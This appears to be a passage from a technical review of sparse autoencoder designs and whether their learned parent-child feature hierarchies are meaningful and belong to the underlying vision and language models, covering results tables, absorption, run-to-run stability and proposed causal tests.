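Grandien and colleagues compared a plain TopK SAE with five other designs: the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, EWG-SAE, MP-SAE and H-SAE. They trained each design on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, using one vector per image. They also used Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that handles text and images, and took one vector for each of an image's 280 patches. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents, of which at most 64 counted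 as active on one input. They trained three of each SAE.

Only H-SAE has explicit parent-child links. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues built a graph using a method from the CFM paper. It links latent $c$ to parent $p$ if at least 90% of $c$'s total activation falls on inputs where $p$ also fires, so weak firings count for little. The researchers then removed small isolated groups and any latent with more than about 300 children, because latents with that many tend to be always active and have no clear meaning. Finally, they removed redundant links, such as a direct link from "birds" to "egg" when "birds" already leads to "chicken" and "chicken" to "egg".

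These are the results for CLIP, averaged over the three runs:

| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents with children | Latents at level 3 or deeper | Overlap between siblings | Similar latents share a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
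| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | – | – | – | – |

The overlap column shows how often two siblings fire together, as a share of the inputs on which at least one fires. The last column is the correlation between how similar two latents are and how deep their closest common ancestor is in the hierarchy.

Most of the hierarchies had two levels, with only a few latents below them. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, which reached five or six levels and had a third of its linked latents at level 3 or deeper. The pattern was similar for the other two models, although the DINOv2 graphs were smaller.

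Some of this extra depth is probably redundant. About 1,700 latents in the nested-sparsity SAE, roughly half of those in its graph, fire together with their closest sibling on more than half of the inputs where either fires. Grandien and colleagues consider these latents potentially redundant. They also found that specificity differed clearly between the first and second levels but little further down. Parents at deeper levels had an active child more often, as would be expected if many latents there were near-duplicates.

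The nested-sparsity SAE also had a looser sparsity constraint than the others during training. Its loss included reconstructions from the 64 strongest latents, the strongest 128, and so on up to all 6,144, while the TopK and nested-dictionary SAEs could use only 64. Weaker pressure for sparsity reduces the benefit of silencing a parent, so the result may reflect the sparsity setting as much as the nesting.

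### Whether the links have meaning

The plain TopK SAE did well on meaning, although nothing in its training encourages a hierarchy. A third of its latents entered the graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. Its weakness was in how the latents fired. Parents often fired more weakly than their children, the strengths of the two were poorly correlated, and when a parent fired, its children usually didn't. Grandien and colleagues note that these firing problems matter little for exploring a model's concepts, but a lot for steering the model through a parent and its children.

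Li and Ren designed EWG-SAE to resolve absorption in language models, but in this test it was no better than TopK and often slightly worse. The nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE fired more consistently than TopK, but most latents in its graph were general, and its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as chance would predict. The settings may have contributed. Its first level had only 96 latents, while 64 latents could fire on each image, so the inner latents probably fired on a large share of images.

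H-SAE shows most clearly that consistent firing doesn't make a hierarchy coherent. Its design makes children fire only with their parents and ensures that an active parent nearly always has an active child. But the children were almost never more specific than their parents. The images that activated a typical child resembled each other about as little as randomly chosen images, so almost any parent was more coherent, and the result doesn't mean that H-SAE learned the hierarchy upside down. One parent responded to scenes of nature and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms, but their children had no recognisable theme.

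Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a language model and found sensible children, such as divorce and engagement under marriage. The two results are compatible because Muchane and colleagues showed selected examples, while Grandien and colleagues averaged over all 5,776 children. The image version also had only 361 parents, 32 of which fired on each image. The average parent therefore fired on about 9% of images, so its 16 children had to divide a very broad category.

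MP-SAE reconstructed CLIP embeddings best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11–14% for the others, but its graph was empty. Grandien and colleagues suggest that this is because its encoder works step by step. Each latent explains only what earlier ones left over, so similar latents rarely fire together.

That explanation doesn't fully excuse the design. On the artificial data where MP-SAE recovered the hierarchy exactly, parents and children did fire together, and the graph method would have found them. Grandien and colleagues also built the graph a second way, by comparing the activations of two latents on the inputs where the child fires. This produced a graph of about 500 latents for MP-SAE, but the children were more specific than their parents in only 3% of links, and the parent fired on only 12% of the child's firings. On Gemma-4, the original method found a single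 parent with its children in two of the three runs and nothing in the third.

### Birds, pools and other groups

Grandien and colleagues also looked at individual hierarchies from the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP. In one, a bird latent has children for various kinds of bird, and the chicken latent has its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appear under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. An egg isn't a kind of chicken, so some of these links express association rather than membership. The egg example also shows why a child may reasonably fire more strongly than its parent, since the evidence for an egg can be stronger than the evidence that it came from a chicken.

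In another hierarchy, the parent is "pool", and its children are swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Billiard tables and swimming pools look different, but CLIP learned from captioned images, and the captions use the same word for both. The SAE has found a grouping that CLIP plausibly uses, although a person sorting photographs would not choose it. If the automatic scores rely on CLIP's own embeddings, they won't reveal that the group is odd, because those embeddings place the two kinds of pool close together.

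Other groups make no sense. A latent that fires on birds against an open sky has children for the moon, plants and birds, which seem to have little in common except that they often occur in the same pictures. Another parent has several children that fire on placeholder graphics. Removing latents without a clear meaning before building the graph would eliminate such noisy children, but not links that come from chance co-occurrence.

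### Partial absorption in every design

In all the designs with a graph, the average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive. But each design had many parents with a negative correlation, which fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training reduces full absorption but remains prone to partial absorption, and that H-SAE's built-in links don't prevent partial absorption either.

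The comparison is less informative about full absorption, because a graph built from co-activation can't link a child to its parent if absorption stops the two from ever firing together. The scores therefore describe only pairs with little or no absorption. Raising the threshold for a link made the graphs smaller but left the designs in roughly the same order, so the exact threshold matters less than the reliance on co-activation.

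None of the scores measures missing links either, so a dictionary with ten perfect families could outscore one with a thousand fairly good ones. Zhang and colleagues started from nested concepts in text instead and found almost no properly nested latents. Their test was much stricter, but it shows that a graph built from latents that fire together may leave out a lot.

Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE whose parents and children fire consistently could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence on text that raising L0 alone doesn't make children fire more consistently with their parents. When they raised L0 from 50 to 100, the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fired fell by about two percentage points in their linked SAEs and about four in separately trained SAEs. These parent-child links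 run between SAEs of different widths, so the figures don't measure absorption within one dictionary.

### Other evaluations of images

*Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine designs on three models that process images and text, using four image collections. It scored only how similar the children of each parent are. Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than TopK SAEs in all twelve combinations of model and collection, often by a wide margin. On ImageNet pictures in Gemma 3, Matryoshka scored 0.69 and TopK scored 0.13.

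This seems to contradict the good sibling scores that Grandien and colleagues found for TopK, but a plain SAE has no parents of its own, so its score depends on how researchers group its latents. In one test on Qwen3-VL, Zhao and colleagues replaced their method's learned parents with ordinary clustering of the decoder directions and got a sibling score of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the Matryoshka SAE. Coherent groups are thus fairly easy to obtain after training, which agrees with the TopK result.

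Zhao and colleagues' cascaded SAE scored highest in all twelve combinations. Like a meta-SAE, it trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it treats the second SAE's latents as parents. Because the two SAEs train together, the first one's directions shift towards ones that the second can easily reconstruct. Levinson's penalty pushes them the other way. In three of the twelve combinations, the median sibling similarity was 1.000. Siblings that similar are activated by practically the same images, so many of them may be copies rather than different cases of a general concept. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether children are more specific than their parents or fire together with them.

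They did test whether the groups are useful for changing a model's output. For ten parent concepts, they raised or lowered the activations of all the children at once while the model described an image, and another model judged whether the concept had appeared or gone:

| Method | Concept appeared | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching group from a Matryoshka SAE | 40.7% | 25.2% |
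| Best single latent of the cascaded SAE | 58.4% | 35.6% |
| Whole group from the cascaded SAE | 67.8% | 40.5% |

The group worked better than its best member, but a single latent already achieved most of the effect.

*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compares what SAEs find in vision models with ImageNet's human-made taxonomy, and reports hierarchical structure in the models' representations. Using this taxonomy avoids judging a hierarchy by the model's own embeddings, but the comparison can assess only the categories the taxonomy contains.

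### Evidence from text

Grandien and colleagues tested only images, and nobody has applied all their requirements to a language model. The evidence from text comes from narrower tests, and some of it agrees with their results.

MP-SAE did poorly on both CLIP and GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small it had the best reconstruction of the designs they compared, but was clearly worse than TopK on feature splitting and absorption. Its latents were also harder to interpret, and became harder still as L0 rose. These results make it less likely that the empty graph on CLIP is specific to image embeddings.

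Cao and colleagues' results also support co-activation as a rough guide to hierarchy, despite the spurious pairs they found. In TopK SAEs, the more completely a parent covered a child's firings, the better its decoder direction tended to match the child's concept. They tried four ways of scoring candidate pairs, and recording only whether each latent fired worked best. Grandien and colleagues similarly got more consistent hierarchies from co-activation than from comparing activation strengths.

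Tests by Shen and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B fit the finding that imposed links can be less meaningful than links found afterwards. Their language-model judge accepted far more of the single-parent links added to a standard SAE after training than of Tree SAE's links. But it accepted slightly more still of the links from AG-SAE, which chooses them during training. The problem therefore seems to be fixing parents by rules that ignore meaning, rather than using links during training.

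Luo and colleagues also used a language model as a judge. They gave it 15 text samples for each of two latents and asked whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. They did not tell it which latent was supposed to be the parent, and it answered only yes or no with a level of confidence, so a pair linked the wrong way round would pass. Grandien and colleagues' specificity score does test the direction, and H-SAE failed that test.

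Luo and colleagues' hierarchies also have fewer children per parent than those on images. Each SAE is twice as wide as the one before, so a parent has about two children on average, compared with about 13 in the TopK graph on CLIP. On average, a child fired on 43% of its parent's firings, compared with 34% for links between separately trained SAEs. That rate is easier to reach with two children per parent than with 13, so it can't be compared directly with how often parents on images have an active child.

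Another measure, which Grandien and colleagues attribute to *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, compares how often children fire with their parent to how often they fire with each other. In a good hierarchy, the first rate should be much higher. Groups of near-copies, such as those in the deeper levels of the nested-sparsity SAE, score well on sibling similarity, but this measure would expose them.

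## Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model

A coherent hierarchy can still come from the training method. A Matryoshka SAE always has an innermost level, and a gated design gives its child latents a parent whatever data it receives. Anyone who concludes from an SAE's hierarchy that the model itself has one relies on four claims:

1. The concepts are nested in the data, so inputs with the child concept also have the parent.
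2. The model represents the parent separately from whatever is particular to the child.
3. The SAE's latents match those representations.
4. The model uses the relation, so that what it computes from the parent holds for each child.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails.

### Recovered or imposed

On one view, hierarchical designs recover structure in the model that flat SAEs distort. A linear probe finds a "starts with S" direction in Gemma-2-2B without any SAE, so SAE training did not create that direction. The sparsity penalty causes a flat SAE's latent for this direction to miss some tokens that start with S. A Matryoshka SAE avoided such gaps in toy data with known features.

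On the other view, hierarchical designs would sort almost any data into general and specific. A small calculation supports this. Suppose that ten concepts have no parent in the model, but that any two of their directions have a cosine of 0.2. One of the ten occurs at a time, equally often and at strength 1. A short Matryoshka prefix has room for one latent for the group, each firing costs $\lambda = 0.1$, and there are no biases. A latent for a single concept removes a squared error of 1 on a tenth of the inputs, which saves 0.09 per input after the penalty. A latent along the average of the ten directions removes 0.28 on every input and saves 0.18. For $K$ concepts with cosine $c$, the general latent's advantage is

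$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,(c - \lambda),$$

so it wins whenever the overlap exceeds the penalty. The group then has a parent latent that fires on all its members, and an analyst who looks at firing patterns will see a sound hierarchy.

The same formula limits the objection, because the general latent has no advantage when the directions are perpendicular, so the nested loss doesn't create parents for directions that have nothing in common. When ten directions overlap equally, each is the sum of a shared component of strength 0.45 and its own remainder of strength 0.89, and the remainders are perpendicular to one another. The parent latent therefore describes the activations correctly. Whether the shared component is a feature depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

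### Nesting in the data and in the activations

The word "short" starts with S whether or not a model has learned anything about spelling. A transformer with random weights is a natural control because it receives the same text, with the same nested categories, as a trained one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. These scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random input vector. A fixed vector for each token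 thus seems enough to produce latents that are easy to describe.

In trained models, the examples that most strongly activated a latent covered a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. In random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. This difference matters for hierarchies because a parent latent has to respond to many tokens. Random input vectors give words starting with S no common direction, so a probe trained on some of these words should fail on the rest. A probe that works on S-words outside its training set is evidence that the model learned to represent the parent.

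Outside spelling, the evidence that models represent parents and children separately is mostly geometric. Besides the perpendicular parent and child directions on which H-SAE and MP-SAE are based, Park and others found, in Plascencia's summary, that language models arrange categories as simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). But in a high-dimensional space, almost any small set of points forms a simplex, and most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Such patterns count as evidence only if they are clearer for real categories than for randomly grouped words.

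### Training again from another start

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second training run should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160m. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

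Absorption could cause some of the mismatch between runs, since different words might absorb a parent feature in different runs. Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause. Allowing more active latents reduced the overlap between runs, and longer training increased it. Absorption falls with more active latents (a higher L0) and grows with longer training, so if it explained the mismatch, both effects should go the other way. They found no absorption in these SAEs, but their measure was designed for the residual stream, not feedforward layers.

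Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7, and the average was about 75%. About half of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The results depended on the design:

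| SAE with 16,384 latents | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK with nested sparsity levels | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

The design with nested sparsity levels, which resembles that of Zaigrajew and colleagues, was more stable than plain TopK. This supports the view that such a loss reduces arbitrary choices, though it makes reconstruction somewhat worse. However, the design has no parent–child links, so the result doesn't show that such links are stable.

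The ReLU row illustrates why a stable result can still be wrong. In the two-feature absorption calculation, the absorbed dictionary is the only one that minimises the L1 penalty, so runs that train well should all learn it, with the same gaps in the parent latent.

Stability separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic interpretability scores could still be high. Stability is therefore a minimum test for a hierarchy, and one that changes completely from run to run is suspect. A parent-child link is harder to reproduce than a single latent, because both latents must reappear and the new run must connect them.

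The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%), and their explanations mentioned a substring far more often (39% compared with 11%). But they were not just noise, because together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

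This could affect hierarchies like H-SAE's, where each parent's children share a low-dimensional space. If a language model stores dog breeds in such a space, the "dog" direction and the space may belong to the model, while the individual child latents may depend on the SAE's random initialization. The lower levels of a learned hierarchy would then be less reliable evidence of the model's own structure than the upper levels.

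### Dictionaries that barely learn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions whose parts they held at random values. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder directions, and a third could move each decoder direction only as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

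| Measure | Baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version has more freedom than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point, while unrelated directions in Gemma's space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of only 0.12 was enough for the "short" latent to absorb "starts with S". Such a dictionary can therefore learn a good deal, so its scores don't show that random directions are as good as trained ones.

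The baselines could still serve as a control for hierarchies. Researchers could add parent-child links to a frozen dictionary and give the pairs to a language-model judge like the one Luo and colleagues used. This would show how many pairs the judge accepts when the directions reflect little or no learning.

### Data with known features

In synthetic data, researchers decide which features exist and which are nested, so they can test directly whether latents match them. Plascencia's study, in which no SAE recovered all 256 features, varied the share of feature pairs that were nested. These are the results for SAEs with 256 latents at the strongest L1 penalty:

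| Nested pairs | Features present per input, on average | Median cosine between a feature and its best latent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 4.9 | 0.54 |
| All | 4.1 | 0.47 |

Alignment was poor even without nesting, so something other than the hierarchy prevented recovery. It got worse only when most pairs were nested, possibly because nested children are rare. A nested child occurs in one input out of 1,024, compared with one in 32 for every other feature, so each child appeared only about 256 times in the 262,144 training inputs. Plascencia proposes a control that keeps the child's frequency constant.

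Dictionary size mattered more than nesting. With a weaker penalty and half the pairs nested, doubling the number of latents raised the share of features that had their own close match from 0.1% to 3.6%. In the 3,300 further runs, the best settings matched 4.6% of features when no pairs were nested and 4.5% when all were.

Plascencia tested only flat ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, so whether hierarchical designs would do better on these data is an open question. Hierarchical designs assume that latents already roughly match features, but most latents here did not. A loss that determines which latents are general would therefore have few suitable latents to act on.

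The opposite control is to train a hierarchical SAE on data without a hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues came close to this by training four SAE designs, including the hierarchical Matryoshka SAE, on 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The features occurred independently, so none was a parent of another. When all features were equally common, the Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

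The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than the other SAEs, and missed some of the most common ones. The nested loss therefore changed which features the SAE found, even though the data had no levels. But Korznikov and colleagues measured feature recovery, not parent-child links. A complete control would search this SAE for parent-child pairs, using the same rule that researchers use on real activations, and count them. The count would probably not be zero, because even in flat SAEs one feature's firing set can contain another's when the data has no nesting, as happened on the overlapping clusters of Zhang and colleagues.

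### When training has only one answer

The features an SAE learns can depend on its random seed because the training problem can have several good solutions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, asked under what conditions it has only one. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two runs on unlimited data give almost the same decoder directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This definition compares runs only with each other, so meeting it is necessary for finding the model's true features but doesn't prove that a run has found them.

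Even if two training runs learn the same directions, they could activate different latents on the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and two mixtures of them that are close to the originals. Any point in their plane is a combination of either pair, with the same error and the same number of active latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist, but not that training finds them. Their construction sometimes needs negative activations, which ordinary SAEs don't allow. Nested concepts produce a similar ambiguity without negative activations. A dictionary with latents for $u$, $v$ and $u + v$ can represent "short" with the first two or with the third alone.

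Their main theorem gives conditions that rule this out:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with low error.
- The directions of the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- For every latent, two random inputs have some chance of sharing that latent and no other. Any two latents must also have some chance of firing on different inputs that share no latent at all.
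- When a given set of latents is active, their strengths vary over a whole region and don't stay on a few fixed values.

Nelson and colleagues had to tighten the requirement on feature strengths after publication, because they found the original too weak while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Toy models in which every feature has strength 1 don't satisfy the new requirement.

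Faithful hierarchies fail the theorem's condition on shared latents. In a faithful dictionary, a child latent fires only when its parent fires, so two inputs that share the child also share the parent, and the child is never the only latent they have in common. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such a dictionary, or any design whose gate enforces this rule. It can cover a fully absorbed dictionary, where the child fires without its parent. It can also cover relations with exceptions, such as rackets and tennis, because any positive chance that two inputs share only the child is enough. The lack of coverage doesn't prove that faithful hierarchies are ambiguous, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

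Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to a TopK SAE, each added to the one before. They allowed negative activations, penalised overlap between latents likely to be active together, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. The table shows how well the active latents of two runs agreed on the same input, as the number active in both divided by the number active in either:

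| Design | Synthetic data | Pythia-160m | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The synthetic result is almost perfect, but the data suited the method. The synthetic concepts took positive and negative values, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent each such concept. No concept was nested in another. The design that did best on the synthetic data did worst on both real models, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to training difficulties. Even in the best result for Pythia-160m, two runs agreed on about 31 of 40 active latents, compared with 23 for plain TopK.

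### Concept lattices

So far, each node of the hierarchy has been a single latent. Zhang and colleagues instead use a *concept lattice*, a structure from a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis, in which a node can contain several latents. Each node pairs a set of inputs with a set of latents. The inputs are all those that activate every latent in the node, and the latents are all those active on every input in the node. One node lies below another if its inputs are a subset of the other's.

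Suppose that an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and one for words about size, and that it sees only three words:

| Word | S latent | Size latent |
|---|---|---|
| "short" | fires | fires |
| "sand" | fires | silent |
| "tall" | silent | fires |

The lattice has four nodes. The top node contains all three words and no latents. Below it, one node contains "short" and "sand" with the S latent, and another contains "short" and "tall" with the size latent. The bottom node contains "short" with both latents. "Short" has its own node with two parents, although no latent is devoted to it. A tree would have to drop one of the parents. But the lattice depends entirely on which latents fire. If another latent absorbed "short" and the S latent stopped firing on it, "short" would no longer appear below the S-words.

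Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to the 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B. All of them were flat, so the results are some of the best evidence for a hierarchy that no designer imposed. For each latent, they looked at the other latents that fired on at least 70% of its tokens and picked the one that fired least often overall. When this upper latent fired on less than 1% of all tokens, it described a broader category in 70% of pairs. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay below one for news media. But 87% of the latents with an upper latent lay below one that fired on more than 1% of all tokens.

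Some pairs of latents also defined concepts that neither latent represented alone. For example, one latent fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting, and the tokens on which both fired were words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". A simple description fitted 31% of such intersections well, compared with 1–4% of the sets of tokens on which one latent fired and the other didn't. Other intersections had no discernible meaning, even where the two latents fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

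The hierarchy need not follow human categories. Zhang and colleagues found tokens that start with "tw" under "w" rather than "t". The letter latents respond to letters near the start of a token, so both cover "tw", and the "w" latent is smaller. A departure from human categories isn't evidence that the SAE invented the hierarchy. CLIP's "pool" group, for example, looks odd but is plausibly the model's own.

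The effect of L0 is a better reason to doubt that the hierarchy belongs to the model. As L0 rose in these SAEs, the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fired went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from absorption to nesting, and then to a parent that covers several unrelated concepts. The model's activations were the same throughout, so at least part of the hierarchy depends on a setting the analyst chose.

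### Evidence that the model uses a parent

A model could contain a "dog" direction that every breed shares and still look up each breed's properties separately. To test whether the model uses the shared direction, researchers have to change it and observe the model's behaviour. The ablation of the "short" latent did this for only one word, and the interventions in *HiPACE* couldn't separate the parent direction's effect from the child's. Neither experiment shows that one parent direction has the same effect on the model's behaviour for many children.

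A stronger test would estimate the "dog" direction from some breeds, then replace the "dog" part with a "cat" part in the activations for a breed left out of the estimate, such as "corgi". If the model relies on the parent feature, its answers about dogs in general, such as what sound the animal makes, should change, but its answers about corgis in particular, such as where the breed comes from, should stay the same. If the model stores the sound separately for each breed, the replacement should change little, or damage both kinds of answer.

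The result would have to hold in many unrelated families of features, because a single family might have an unusually convenient geometry. Removing or replacing the direction is more informative than adding it, since a large enough addition can push activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. Repeating the test with directions of the same size, drawn at random or taken from a sibling feature, would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

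The parent latent should also do better than the best latent from a frozen dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines matched trained SAEs on causal editing, so a successful edit alone is weak evidence that the SAE found the direction the model uses.

Even this would test only whether the model reads the parent direction, not whether it uses the relation between parent and child. To test that relation, researchers could introduce an invented word in the prompt as a breed of dog and ask what sound the animal makes. If the word's activation gains the "dog" direction, and removing that direction stops the model from answering "bark", the new child has inherited a property through its parent.
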